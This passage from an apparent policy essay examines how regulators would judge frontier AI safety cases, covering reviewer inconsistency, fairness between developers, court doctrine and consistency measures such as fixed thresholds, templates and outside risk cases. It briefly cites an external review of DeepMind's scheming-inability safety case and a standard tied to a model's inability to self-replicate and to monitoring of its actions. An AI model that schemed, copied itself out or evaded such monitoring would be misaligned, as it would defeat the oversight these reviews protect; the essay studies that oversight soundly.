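But assigning the level would be difficult. A laboratory can usually look up the biosafety level for a known virus, because scientists have studied how it spreads and whom it harms. An assessor could not look up the level for a new model. She would have to rely on tests, and the result could depend on how well she elicited the model's abilities and whether she counted refusals as successes. The agencies could publish a scale within six months. But if the Institute for Security and Technology is right that building the evaluation methods will take years, assessors probably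 could not apply that scale consistently.

The proposal would also place teams of federal examiners inside the companies that develop the most advanced models. The examiners would have full access to facilities and models, and would test whether the safeguards match each model's risk. They would assess only national security, not content moderation or business decisions. Unlike METR's staff at Anthropic, they would not need an invitation, and they would apply the same hazard scale at every company. They might still disagree with one another, as American bank examiners do despite sharing a scale.

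A third part of the proposal would require developers of AI for high-risk military and intelligence work to document the risks, undergo independent testing before deployment and disclose known problems to the government. Companies that knowingly hid serious risks or recklessly ignored warning signs could face penalties if harm resulted. To establish recklessness, a court would have to judge what a careful company would have done, and it could use the hazard scale to assess the company's conduct.

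Congress has more formal proposals to consider. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three, all of which would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates models | Government evaluators embedded in the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
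| How binding it is | Models must meet safety standards set by the government | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model | No binding federal safety standards |

None of the three would override stronger state laws, so developers could face a federal assessment on top of those in California, New York and Illinois.

The regulator's judgement would matter most visibly under the MONITOR Act, since every advanced model would need a decision before release. According to Hashim and colleagues, this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. A formal licence would at least give developers a legal procedure to rely on. The FRONTIER Act would give assessors the most room to use different criteria, because the verification organisations would have no binding federal standards to apply.

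Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills, although most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. It would let the Commerce Secretary block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, which is a very broad standard. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. Unless the center also chose those limits, each company would still write some of the rules it is assessed against, even under this bill.

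## What varying judgement means for fairness and predictability

Fairness requires that two companies get the same verdict if their models pose the same risk and their evidence about it is equally good. Frontier developers compete for the same customers, so a wrong verdict against one also helps the others. If a company has to wait six months for a second review, its competitors may release better models in the meantime.

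### When two developers are alike

Only a handful of companies build complete frontier systems, and a safety case holds for just one system in one setting. Developers also release models in different ways. Buhl and colleagues mention publishing a model's weights and letting users send requests to a model that stays on the company's own computers.

Suppose one company keeps a very capable model on its own servers, where it monitors use and can switch the model off. Another publishes the weights of a weaker model, which it trained without texts that could help someone make a biological weapon. Anyone can run this second model and remove its safeguards, and the company cannot take it back. Experts put the chance of a catastrophe from each model at one in ten million per year.

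The two cases are alike by that estimate, but the first company can watch what users do and correct a mistake, whereas the second has to be right before it publishes anything. A reviewer could reasonably ask the second company for stronger evidence of the same level of risk. The second company could answer that thieves might steal its competitor's weights, which would make the monitoring useless. Reviewers who disagree about which differences matter will also disagree about what is fair.

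The order of release raises a similar problem. If a model with some dangerous ability is already public, a second model with the same ability adds less danger than the first did. A reviewer who counts only the added danger would let the second company release its model with weaker safeguards, and the first company would feel punished for releasing first. If the reviewer instead ignored what is already public, both companies would be held to the same standard, but the reviewer might block a model that adds hardly any danger.

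With so few developers, unfair treatment is also hard to detect. New York's immigration judges had each decided so many cases that researchers could show they were inconsistent. But if five frontier developers each submit one safety case and two fail, nobody can tell from the verdicts whether those two had weaker cases or stricter reviewers.

### Two equally safe developers

Suppose two developers are alike, and each has a 70 percent chance of passing, depending on who reviews its case and when. The chance that the first passes and the second fails is 0.7 × 0.3, or 21 percent. The reverse is equally likely, so the two get different verdicts 42 percent of the time.

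| Each developer's chance of passing | Both pass | Both fail | Different verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 70% | 49% | 9% | 42% |
| 90% | 81% | 1% | 18% |
| 99% | 98% | 0.01% | 2% |

Unequal treatment becomes more likely as the number of developers grows. Five equally safe developers, each with a 70 percent chance of passing, would all get the same verdict only 17 percent of the time.

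These figures assume that the two verdicts are independent. Suppose instead that the regulator is about to appoint a new chief reviewer, and there is a 30 percent chance that it will choose someone strict enough to fail both developers. Anyone else would pass both. Each developer still has a 70 percent chance of passing, but both always get the same verdict.

Neither developer can predict its verdict any better in this second version than in the first. Both would have to plan for a 30 percent chance of failure, although the regulator would not be treating either unfairly relative to the other. Fairness depends on how far all developers share the causes of variation, while predictability depends on whether a developer can learn those causes before the review. The verdict becomes quite predictable once the regulator has announced the new reviewer and developers know how strict that reviewer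 is.

### Severity, pattern and occasion

*Noise*, which Sibony and Sunstein wrote with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, distinguishes three kinds of unwanted variation, using the example of two judges sentencing the same ten offenders. One judge may be harsher on average, which is level noise. The judges may also rank the offenders differently, perhaps because one is especially hard on repeat offenders. This is pattern noise, which is often the largest of the three. Either judge might also give a different sentence when tired or in a hurry, which is occasion noise.

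The total variation can be large. In a study of criminal sentencing that Sibony and Sunstein describe, the average sentence was seven years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years. Insurance underwriters in another study varied five times as much as their managers had expected. Nobody has yet measured the three kinds of variation separately among reviewers of frontier safety cases, but distinguishing them helps show which would be unfair.

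If a single regulator is equally strict with every developer, none gains an advantage over another. The regulator may be too strict or too lenient overall, but that is a problem of validity rather than fairness. Differences in strictness become unfair when different people within the agency review different developers. Some bank examiners, for instance, are persistently stricter than others, and Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026) found that banks with an unexpectedly lenient examiner tended to take more risk afterwards.

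Pattern noise can be unfair even when one person reviews every case. Suppose the pass mark is 60 out of 100. One developer relies mainly on tests showing that its model lacks dangerous abilities, while an equally safe competitor relies mainly on monitoring what its model does.

| | Developer relying on tests | Developer relying on monitoring | Reviewer's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer who trusts tests | 70, pass | 50, fail | 60 |
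| Reviewer who trusts monitoring | 50, fail | 70, pass | 60 |

Two reviewers can be equally strict and still disagree about which of two developers should pass. Each might also reach the same verdicts if they reviewed the cases again a week later. A regulator that checked only whether its reviewers were equally strict and repeated their own verdicts would miss this disagreement. The assurance and alignment schools of safety-case writing could produce this sort of variation, since reviewers from the two schools look for different evidence.

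Occasion noise, which also appeared when Cyra and Górski's students rated the same arguments twice, affects developers at random. A company that submits many cases will get some decisions that are too lenient and some that are too harsh, but a company that releases one model a year could have its only release blocked because a reviewer was having a bad week.

Some jurisdictions may be stricter than others, just as some reviewers are. Agarwal and colleagues found such differences between federal and state bank supervisors. If the European Commission turns out to be stricter than the American states, developers that sell in both places will all face the Commission's stricter judgement, but a developer that stays out of Europe will not.

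Some variation also comes from information that only the assessor has. Beyhaghi and colleagues explained 70 to 80 percent of the variation in bank ratings with a statistical benchmark, and ratings departed from it more when examiners had more access to private information. A reviewer inside a company may therefore treat two developers differently for a good reason that outsiders cannot see. For example, the reviewer may have learned that one company's engineers routinely ignore their own monitoring alerts.

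### How companies respond to an uncertain line

Developers decide how much to spend on safety before they know how a reviewer will judge them. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985) uses a theoretical model to show that an uncertain standard can make a company either too careful or not careful enough. The paper contains no data on how real companies behave.

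They assume that the company wants to maximise its expected profit, and that if it violates the standard it has to pay for all the expected harm from its conduct. If the standard is clear and set at the best level for society, the company takes exactly the care required, because less would make it liable and more would cost money without benefiting it.

When the standard is uncertain, two things pull in opposite directions. The company might get away with taking less care, which encourages it to do so. But taking more care also reduces the chance that it will have to pay at all, which can encourage it to do more than society would want. Calfee and Craswell express this as

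(1 − F) × L′ − F′ × L

where L is the expected harm at the socially best level of care, and L′ is the extra harm from slightly less care. F is the probability that a court or regulator finds a violation at that level, and F′ is how much this probability rises if the company takes slightly less care. If the result is positive, the company has reason to take too little care. If it is negative, the company has reason to take too much.

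An invented example shows both outcomes. A developer can spend up to $40 million on safeguards. Spending $20 million is best for society because it minimises the sum of spending and expected harm. In the last two columns, the percentage is the chance that reviewers find a violation. All other figures are in millions of dollars.

| Spending on safeguards | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Company's cost, clear standard | Company's cost, reviewers differ a little | Company's cost, reviewers differ a lot |
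|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 (100%) | 43.2 (54%) |
| 10 | 55 | 65 | 65 | 59.5 (90%) | **38.6** (52%) |
| 20 | 40 | **60** | **20** | 40 (50%) | 40 (50%) |
| 30 | 32 | 62 | 30 | **33.2** (10%) | 45.4 (48%) |
| 40 | 28 | 68 | 40 | 40 (0%) | 52.9 (46%) |

When reviewers differ a little, the company spends $30 million, because the last $10 million cuts its chance of being found in violation from 50 to 10 percent. When they differ a lot, it spends only $10 million, because another $10 million would hardly affect the verdict. In both cases, a company that spends the right amount has an even chance of passing. So reviewers who are as likely to be too strict as too lenient can still distort what companies do, which is one of Calfee and Craswell's main conclusions.

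The result depends on the penalty. If a company pays only for the harm beyond what a compliant company would have caused, a slight violation costs it almost nothing. Calfee and Craswell show that it then has no reason to do more than the standard requires, so uncertainty can only make it less careful. A fixed fine has to be larger when the verdict depends less on the company's conduct. To make the company in the table raise its spending from $10 million to $20 million, the fine would have to exceed $25 million if reviewers differ a little, and $500 million if they differ a lot. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would not change the company's spending in either case.

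A regulator that can block a release has a far stronger threat, since blocking it could cost the company much more than $1 million. Developers would then probably take too many precautions more often than too few, as long as better safeguards clearly improved their chances of approval. People worried about catastrophes might welcome the extra care, but a company unsure what its reviewers want may spend the money on whatever would impress most reviewers, such as a longer safety case.

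Requiring approval in advance can also change who gains from uncertainty. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017) summarises a model by law professors Scott Baker and Alex Raskolnikov. In their model, uncertainty about the law hurts companies when officials pursue the worst violations first, because it raises the chance that a given violation will look serious. When officials' strictness depends on things unrelated to a company's efforts, such as the agency's budget, uncertainty does not change the company's average result. But when a company needs approval from a cautious regulator, which approves only cases that are clearly good enough, more uncertainty helps the company because its case has a better chance of looking much stronger than it is.

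Variation in reviewers' judgement can help a company whose case falls somewhat short of what a cautious regulator wants. Suppose the regulator approves only cases that score at least 70. If reviewers' scores fall evenly within 5 points of the score a case deserves, a case worth 62 never passes and a case worth 78 always does. If the scores fall evenly within 20 points, the weaker case passes 30 percent of the time and the stronger one only 70 percent. The wider variation lowers the better developer's chance of approval and raises the worse one's, which is unfair to the careful company and dangerous for everyone else.

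Companies generally say they want clarity. In a survey that Baker and Raskolnikov cite, three quarters of 2,580 businesses in 35 jurisdictions said they would accept higher taxes in return for clearer rules on tax planning. Muchmore adds that a field of law that swings between certainty and uncertainty is probably worse than one with a steady, moderate amount of uncertainty. A developer can plan for a known 10 percent chance of failure, but would struggle if the regulator changed its approach after every election or scandal.

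### Delay and the advantage of being known

The best evidence on delay comes from medical devices in the United States, which need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Ariel Stern, in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), found that the first company to seek approval for a new type of high-risk device waited 7.2 months (34 percent) longer than the companies that followed it. She estimates that this delay costs at least 7 percent of the total cost of bringing such a device to market.

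Stern found that approval times were largely unrelated to how novel a device was. The problem seems to have been that the FDA did not know how to judge the evidence and companies did not know what evidence to collect, rather than that regulators needed time to understand new technology. According to the Smith School of Business's *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*, approval times for later applicants fell by about 40 percent, or 6.1 months, after the FDA published guidance on nine types of device.

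The first frontier developer to submit a new kind of safety case would be in much the same position, and its competitors could learn from its review. Delay also matters more to companies with less money. Stern found that the share of financially constrained firms was 25 to 52 percent lower among pioneers than among the firms that came next. This fits the idea that small firms avoid going first because they cannot afford to wait, though they may also have other reasons to follow.

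Companies that the regulator knows well tend to wait less time for approval. Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004), in *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, studied 766 drugs submitted to the FDA between 1979 and 2000. Larger firms got faster approvals, and the FDA's familiarity with them accounted for 30 to 55 percent of their advantage. Part of the rest came from the FDA's tendency to favour the first drugs for a disease, because patients press hardest for approval when they have no treatment.

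Carpenter and colleagues explain the effect of familiarity without assuming bad faith. An agency that approves an unsafe drug damages its reputation, and recalling the drug does not repair the damage. The agency therefore has reason to wait for more information before approving a drug, but it needs less information about a company it already knows. By this reasoning, a familiar company could get faster approvals even if its safety record were slightly worse than average. Two companies with equally good drugs would then wait different lengths of time because one had applied more often.

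They also found no consistent evidence that larger firms used political influence to get faster approvals. The advantage may not be permanent, as a study they cite by Mary Olson found that it had disappeared in later years.

Closer contact with the regulator seems to help newcomers most. *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025), by the think tank the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), discusses an FDA programme that gives companies extra guidance on promising drugs. Less experienced companies in the programme cut the time between starting their final trials and submitting an application by more than experienced ones did. Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, found that when the FDA deregulated some types of medical device, innovation increased most among smaller firms with less regulatory experience. Deregulation removes paperwork as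 well as judgement, so this result shows that approval is a greater burden for small firms, but not that inconsistent reviewers are the cause.

Anthropic may already have some of this advantage with METR, which has been reading its risk reports since 2025. A new developer with an equally good argument would have to explain terms and methods that METR's staff already understand from Anthropic's reports. Nobody has measured whether this familiarity makes METR's verdicts more favourable. It could equally make them harsher, because people who know a company well know where to look for problems.

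### Favours and the choice of assessor

Officials with discretion can use it to favour companies that may later hire them. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, a study of American patent examiners, reports that examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. They were also more lenient towards other firms where they might find work, especially in years when firms were hiring examiners. Other inventors cited these patents less often, which suggests examiners were approving weaker applications.

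Agarwal and colleagues found no such effect among bank supervisors, so discretion does not always lead to favours. Frontier AI may be more like the patent office than bank supervision, because few people can assess a frontier model and the companies they would assess are among the most likely to offer them their next job. This comparison is based only on incentives, since nobody has studied the career moves of people who review safety cases.

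Companies can also look for a lenient assessor. American banks can change the authority that charters them, which also changes their main supervisor. *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings* (Rezende, 2014) found that banks got better ratings after switching. Rezende used differences in the fees that authorities charge to separate the effect of switching from other changes at the bank. Banks that switched also failed more often than others with the same rating, so the new supervisors had apparently been too generous. Rezende thinks the results are consistent with regulators competing for banks.

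However, the University of Missouri's *Banks can choose their own regulators* describes a study of 600 banks founded between 1992 and 1998, many of which chose the strictest regulator available. Karen Schnatterly, one of the researchers, suggests that banks which look safe may expect a strict regulator to scrutinise them less, and so gain a good reputation with little effort. A frontier developer might similarly hire an evaluator known for being demanding because customers would trust the result.

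A frontier developer can choose a favourable auditor more easily than a favourable regulator. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a model on the European market, wherever it is based, so a developer can avoid the Commission only by giving up European customers. But if a company could privately consult three auditors and hire the most favourable, and each independently had a 30 percent chance of passing its model, there would be a 66 percent chance that at least one would pass it. This could happen even if every auditor gave an honest opinion and the company bribed or misled no one.

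### When one rule for everyone is unfair

Replacing judgement with a single rule would remove many of these problems but create others. Suppose a regulator required every developer to monitor how people use its models and to withdraw a model within 24 hours of a serious incident. A company that runs its model on its own servers could comply fairly cheaply, but one that publishes its model's weights could not comply at all, however weak and harmless the model was. Every assessor would reach the same verdict, but the second company could still complain that the regulator had treated different cases alike.

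Economists have studied the same problem in accident law, where everyone has to take the care of a "reasonable person" although taking care is harder for some people than for others. The standard result is that a common level of care is too high for some people and too low for others. In *Differentiation through Legal Uncertainty*, Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci (2024) argue that uncertainty about the required level of care can reduce this problem, which is an unusual defence of varying judgement.

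A vague legal standard can lead people to take different amounts of care in two ways. First, those for whom care is cheap have reason to take more, and those for whom it is expensive take less, whereas under a clear standard people with very different costs all take exactly the required care. Second, people guess what is "reasonable" partly from their own circumstances, so someone who can take care cheaply will assume that others can too, and will expect the law to demand more.

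The second would probably be weak among frontier developers, who publish their safety frameworks and know roughly what their competitors do. The first is awkward for catastrophic risk. It may be efficient for a company to use fewer safeguards if they are expensive for it, but the people its model could hurt have no reason to accept greater danger because protecting them costs more. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci also assume that society wants to minimise the combined cost of accidents and precautions, a disputed aim when an accident could kill thousands of people.

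Established companies may also shape a rule before anyone applies it. Carpenter and colleagues describe a long tradition in economics that says existing firms use regulation to keep competitors out, although their own results did not support this explanation for drug approvals. A large developer could propose requiring a test that it already runs, or a safeguard that only companies with their own data centres can afford. If the regulator adopted the proposal, the developer would keep its advantage even if assessors applied the rule with perfect consistency.

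Muchmore argues that appeals to certainty are rarely neutral about who gains and loses, and that they often serve as "window dressing" for arguments about distribution. A company that calls for clear rules may sincerely want predictability, but it usually also has views on what the rules should require.

Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with broad principles for frontier AI, partly on the assumption that developers can handle regulatory uncertainty. That assumption is plausible for a company with billions of dollars in revenue and a large legal department, but less so for a newer developer that has raised enough money to train one frontier model and needs to release it to stay in business. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that more rules might be better if their assumptions are wrong.

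### What the law requires

British courts give companies only limited protection against inconsistent treatment. The leading case began when the Office of Fair Trading, the predecessor of the Competition and Markets Authority, investigated companies for fixing tobacco prices. Several settled in 2008, admitting wrongdoing in return for smaller penalties. UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2018) explains that officials assured one of them that it would benefit from any successful appeal by others, even if it did not appeal itself.

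Other companies appealed and won. Gallaher, a tobacco company that had also settled but had received no such assurance, asked in 2012 for the same treatment. The authority refused, and in 2018 the Supreme Court decided in the authority's favour. Administrative Law Matters' *“Unfairness” in Administrative Law* quotes Lord Carnwath's view that British law "does not recognise equal treatment as a distinct principle of administrative law". Consistency is "generally desirable", but it is not an absolute rule.

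A British regulator still has to act rationally. Carter explains in *Public and regulatory* that this includes treating like cases alike unless there is a valid reason not to. The regulator decides whether it has one, and a court can review whether that decision was rational. In the Gallaher case, the authority's reason was that the original assurance had been a mistake, and that Gallaher had neither heard of the assurance nor relied on it when settling. By the same logic, if a future British AI regulator mistakenly passed one developer's weak safety case, a competitor with an equally weak case could not insist on being passed too.

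In the United States, courts can set aside a federal agency's decision as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency treats similar cases differently without explaining why. In *Melody Music v. FCC* (1965), the Federal Communications Commission had refused to renew the licence of a small radio station whose owners had been involved in rigged television quiz shows, but had renewed the licences of NBC, the network that broadcast such shows. The court sent the decision back and told the commission to explain why any differences between the two mattered, but did not require it to reach the same verdict for both.

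American law also requires fair notice. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), a federal appeals court accepted the Environmental Protection Agency's interpretation of its own rule on toxic chemicals, but cancelled General Electric's fine because the company could not have known the agency would read the rule that way. The same court had applied the principle to rejected licence applications in 1987. A developer that failed a review because of an unpublished threshold could rely on these cases, though a regulator might reply that everyone knew the standard was broad.

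Neither principle does much to limit leniency. American courts rarely review an official's decision not to enforce the law, so a developer sued by California's Attorney General would find it hard to win by pointing out that a competitor was not sued. The federal statute on arbitrary decisions also does not cover state officials, although the constitutional requirement of fair notice does.

EU law is formally stricter. Under the principle of equal treatment, the Commission may not treat comparable situations differently, or different situations in the same way, without an objective justification. The rule against treating different situations in the same way lets a company argue against a uniform requirement that fits its model badly. In practice, the courts allow considerable latitude. When the steelmaker Arcelor complained that the EU's emissions trading scheme covered steel but left out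 the chemical and aluminium industries, the Court of Justice agreed in 2008 that the industries were comparable. It still upheld the scheme, because lawmakers could reasonably introduce something so new and complex in stages. Under EU law, as in the British courts, a company cannot claim the benefit of an unlawful favour to someone else.

The principle of legal certainty requires EU rules to be clear and precise enough for people to know their obligations. It allows broad terms such as "systemic risk" if a company with good advice can foresee roughly how the Commission will apply them. Companies will find this difficult until the Commission has published some decisions under the AI Act.

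These duties apply to each authority separately. If the Commission demands new safeguards for a model that American officials consider acceptable, the developer cannot cite the American assessment as proof of unequal treatment, because no court can require the two governments to be equally strict.

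## Ways to make regulator judgement more consistent

Courts correct only some kinds of unequal treatment, so a regulator that wants consistent verdicts needs its own methods. It can settle some questions before a safety case arrives, have reviewers check one another's work during the review, and study its decisions afterwards. Researchers have tested few of these methods on safety cases, so much of the evidence comes from studies of restaurant inspectors and patent examiners.

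### Fixing the definition of harm and the confidence level

A regulator can prevent some disagreements by stating in advance which harms count as severe and how confident a reviewer must be that the model will not cause them. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) recommends that regulators accept only lower probabilities for worse outcomes. It cites a civil aviation grid that combines five levels of likelihood with five levels of severity and marks the unacceptable combinations. Its example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe is anything below 0.1 percent.

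Suppose four reviewers, A, B, C and D, separately assess the same invented safety case, in which a developer argues that a model used by its own staff will not cause severe harm in the next year. All four put the chance of an incident costing between $100 million and $1 billion at 3 percent. A, B and C trust the developer's tests and put the chance of an incident costing more than $1 billion at 0.4 percent. D thinks the tests are too narrow and puts that chance at 2 percent.

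The regulator first lets the reviewers choose their own criteria. Reviewer A counts any loss above $100 million as severe, while the others use the $1 billion threshold that DeepMind's outside reviewers adopted. The regulator's reviewers also require different levels of confidence, and B's corresponds to the 0.1 percent in Clymer and colleagues' example. The percentages beside the verdicts show how confident each reviewer is that no severe harm will occur.

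| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a loss between $100 million and $1 billion | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Chance of a loss above $1 billion | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 2% |
| Own line for severe harm | $100 million | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Own required confidence | 99% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |
| Verdict on own criteria | Fail (96.6%) | Fail (99.6%) | Pass (99.6%) | Pass (98%) |
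| Verdict with the line fixed at $1 billion | Pass (99.6%) | Fail (99.6%) | Pass (99.6%) | Pass (98%) |
| Verdict with the confidence also fixed at 99% | Pass (99.6%) | Pass (99.6%) | Pass (99.6%) | Fail (98%) |

Setting the same line for every reviewer brings A into agreement with C, and setting the same confidence level does the same for B. Neither had disagreed with C about the model. D still disagrees with C about the tests, which was hidden before because D's low pass mark meant that both passed the case. The split has only gone from two against two to three against one, but the reviewers now know what they have to discuss, and better tests could settle the disagreement.

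If the regulator had required 99.9 percent confidence, all four would have failed the case. But their agreement would be a poor reason to choose that level, because the choice determines how much risk the public bears and which models people can use.

Reviewers applying a fixed threshold can still disagree about whether a model caused a harm and how large the harm was. Suppose a model wrote a faulty software update, an engineer approved it, and the resulting outage cost $2 billion. Clymer and colleagues would say that the model caused the outage if it would have been unlikely without the model's direct involvement. One reviewer might judge that it was unlikely, while another might answer that engineers often write faulty updates themselves. They could also disagree about whether to count lost business as well as repairs. Stating a criterion costs very little money, but someone with authority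 has to say publicly that a certain chance of severe harm is acceptable.

### Guidance on evidence

Guidance could reduce the disagreement between C and D about what the tests prove. Clymer and colleagues want regulators to publish guidelines on how they will assess safety cases, similar to the principles that Britain's nuclear regulator gives its inspectors. Developers would then know what evidence to collect, and outside experts could criticise the guidelines before anyone relied on them.

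Their paper suggests what such guidelines might contain. A developer who claims that its model cannot do something dangerous should first train the model on human demonstrations of similar but safe tasks, and show that it still fails them. The developer should also show a margin of safety by testing easier versions of those tasks. A model that fails at the real difficulty might succeed with slightly better prompting, and reviewers can reasonably disagree about how likely that is. If the model also fails a much easier version, even a reviewer who distrusts the tests has less reason to reject the case. The margin therefore makes the verdict depend less on who reviews the case.

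There is only indirect evidence that clearer guidance makes reviewers agree more. American nuclear officials blamed unclear guidance for some of their inconsistency, and the FDA approved medical devices faster after publishing guidance on them. Guidance also takes expert time to write and goes out of date. Companies may treat it as binding even when the regulator calls it advice, as in British nuclear regulation.

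The hard standards that Clymer and colleagues favour would go further than guidelines. In their example, based on an Anthropic policy, a model is likely safe if it cannot survive and copy itself on the internet without help, or if its weights are secure and the developer monitors its actions well enough. Reviewers would check these conditions instead of assessing a new argument for each model. That would remove much of the variation, though "well enough" still requires judgement. The regulator would rely on the same general argument, that models meeting these conditions are likely safe, for every model. If that argument were wrong, careful reviewers would all pass the same dangerous models.

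### Templates and writing to the template

Templates make it easier to find the argument in a long document. Clymer and colleagues set out a standard structure for cases which claim that a model lacks dangerous abilities. A red team lists the strategies that users or the model could use to cause a catastrophe, and designs safe tasks that the model would be able to do if it could carry out any of those strategies. The developer then shows that the model fails these tasks even after training on them, that this training reliably brings out hidden abilities, and that the model will not acquire the dangerous abilities while it is in use. Finally, the developer has to show that the red team was about as good at finding dangerous strategies as the users and models it stood in for.

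Two reviewers who receive a case in this form are less likely to reconstruct different arguments from it. They also notice more easily when a claim is missing. A developer might otherwise leave out the last claim, about the red team's skill, because it is hard to support.

The Assurance 2.0 method allows for larger reusable parts called "theories". Barrett and colleagues explain in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* that a theory describes an assurance method and the argument for trusting it. Developers could in principle assemble much of a safety case from a library of theories, and reviewers would only have to check that each one suits the model and that the developer has met its conditions. DeepMind's case cited no outside theories, so Barrett and colleagues could not test this.

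Developers might do only what the template requires. If they have to state whether they trained the model on the test tasks, they can train it on a few examples for an afternoon and truthfully answer yes. If the template omits a hazard, they have no reason to mention it. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that become bureaucratic exercises in confirming that a system is safe. A template could make this worse while making reviewers look more consistent, because they would all check the same boxes and miss the same problem.

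A regulator could reduce the risk by asking developers to explain why each part of the template fits their model, and to list hazards that the template leaves out. Barrett and colleagues also want developers to state in the safety case what observed behaviour would make it invalid. A developer who copied a standard argument without thinking about the model would find that hard to do. However, these safeguards give reviewers more to disagree about, because developers write the answers in their own words.

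### Reviewing separately before conferring

Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers assess a case individually before discussing it, as they did themselves. They also think reviewers should work out how the system could cause harm before reading the developer's account. Without these steps, the first confident opinion may steer everyone else's. Separate notes also record how much the reviewers disagreed before the discussion, which nobody can reconstruct afterwards.

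Averaging separate scores also reduces random variation. Suppose individual reviewers' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. If four reviewers are independent, the standard deviation of their average score is 10 / √4, or 5 points. But if half of the variance comes from something the four share, such as having trained in the same school of safety engineering, it is √(50 + 50/4), or about 7.9 points. Even a hundred such reviewers would only reduce it to about 7.1, so a regulator would do better to mix reviewers from different backgrounds.

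Separate assessment works best as a first stage, followed by discussion. If one reviewer finds a fatal flaw that the other three missed, they should discuss it and the three should change their minds, rather than all four averaging their judgements. Separate assessment also takes a lot of work, because every reviewer has to read the whole case. One round of reviewing DeepMind's fairly short public case took about four person-months, and a second independent team would presumably need about as much again.

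### Trials of peer review

Ho's trial with restaurant inspectors in Seattle and King County is the best evidence that a second opinion improves consistency. Inspectors who worked in pairs one day a week recorded more violations when inspecting alone than the control group did, and seemed to vary less. They also met weekly to identify the health code items that had caused disagreement and to develop guidance and training on them.

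The trial tested pairing, discussion, guidance and training together, so it cannot show which of them mattered. If most of the benefit came from the guidance, a regulator could get it more cheaply by pairing reviewers only long enough to find the unclear items. It is also unclear whether inspectors recorded more violations because they had become better at noticing real problems or just more willing to write them down. Ho says only that variation "appeared" to decrease.

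The programme took up about a tenth of the participants' inspection time, because on one day in five they worked in pairs, with each pair doing the work of one inspector. The weekly sessions took more time. The county then made peer review permanent for all its food inspectors, but only once a month or every two months. Nobody seems to have tested whether less frequent review works as well.

Inspectors also get far more practice than a safety-case reviewer would. A pair of inspectors could find several disagreements in a day, while reviewers who see three safety cases a year would need a long time to discover which parts of their guidance they interpret differently.

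*Improving Scientific Judgments in Law and Government* (Ho and Ouellette, 2020) describes a related trial in which outside experts advised officials. American patent examiners have an average of 19 hours for each application and may have little experience in its field. Over three years, 336 prominent scientists commented on randomly selected applications. The research team edited the comments to meet the patent office's requirements and submitted them.

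In a trial, patent examiners who received comments from scientists searched more, cited more scientific literature, and were less likely to grant the patent in the first round. But the effects were substantially weaker than earlier writers had expected, and the costs were much higher, largely because turning the comments into something an examiner could use took so much work. The trial shows that outside criticism can change what officials do, but it did not test whether two examiners would agree more after reading it. An AI regulator that invited academics to comment on a safety case would probably need staff to connect each comment to a particular claim in it.

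Boudreau similarly concludes in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* that experiments on peer review in general show changes in reviewers' behaviour more clearly than any improvement in their judgement. The evidence also suggests that peer review filters out weak submissions more reliably than it ranks strong ones. Safety-case reviewers might likewise agree easily about a careless case but still disagree about a good one close to the pass mark.

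### Risk cases by outsiders

Reviewers often disagree because one has thought of an objection that the other has not. Clymer and colleagues propose that outside experts write a "risk case", arguing that the system is dangerous, for the regulator to read alongside the developer's safety case. They compare this to putting the AI system on trial. Ideally the two sides would answer each other several times and meet in person, as happens at the FDA's advisory committees. There, outside experts discuss a product, usually in public, and vote on it. Regulators could fund skilled red teams so that at least as much expert effort goes into the risk case as into the safety case.

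If all reviewers read the same strong objections, the verdict depends less on which objections each one happens to think of. However, it then depends on the skill of the red team that writes the risk case, so a developer facing a skilled team could fail while an equally safe competitor facing a mediocre one passes. The regulator could limit this by giving similar cases to the same team, or by having its own reviewers list their doubts before they read the risk case.

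Haddon-Cave, who investigated the Nimrod crash, proposed turning safety cases into risk cases so that people would look for possible failures. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence rejected the idea. They also note that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, and that the International AI Safety Report has since repeated Clymer and colleagues' recommendation. The rejection is a weaker argument against a risk case that accompanies a safety case, since the developer would still have to show that its system is safe.

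Barrett and colleagues' counter-cases show that outsiders can write something similar from public documents. In their counter-case on human oversight, they point out that AI systems work faster than employees, can all make the same mistake at once, and may produce more than people can check. A reviewer focused on the test scores could easily miss these problems. But nobody has measured whether reviewers who read such a document agree more than those who do not.

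### Practice on cases already decided

Reviewers can also practise on old or invented cases, giving separate verdicts and then comparing them. America's nuclear regulator used a shared exercise to find out how its regions differed. A frontier AI regulator has even more reason to do this because it will receive few real cases. If 12 reviewers each assess four practice cases, the regulator gets 48 verdicts and can compare 66 pairs of reviewers on each case. DeepMind's scheming case would be a good candidate because it is public and reviewers could check their findings against those of Barrett and colleagues afterwards.

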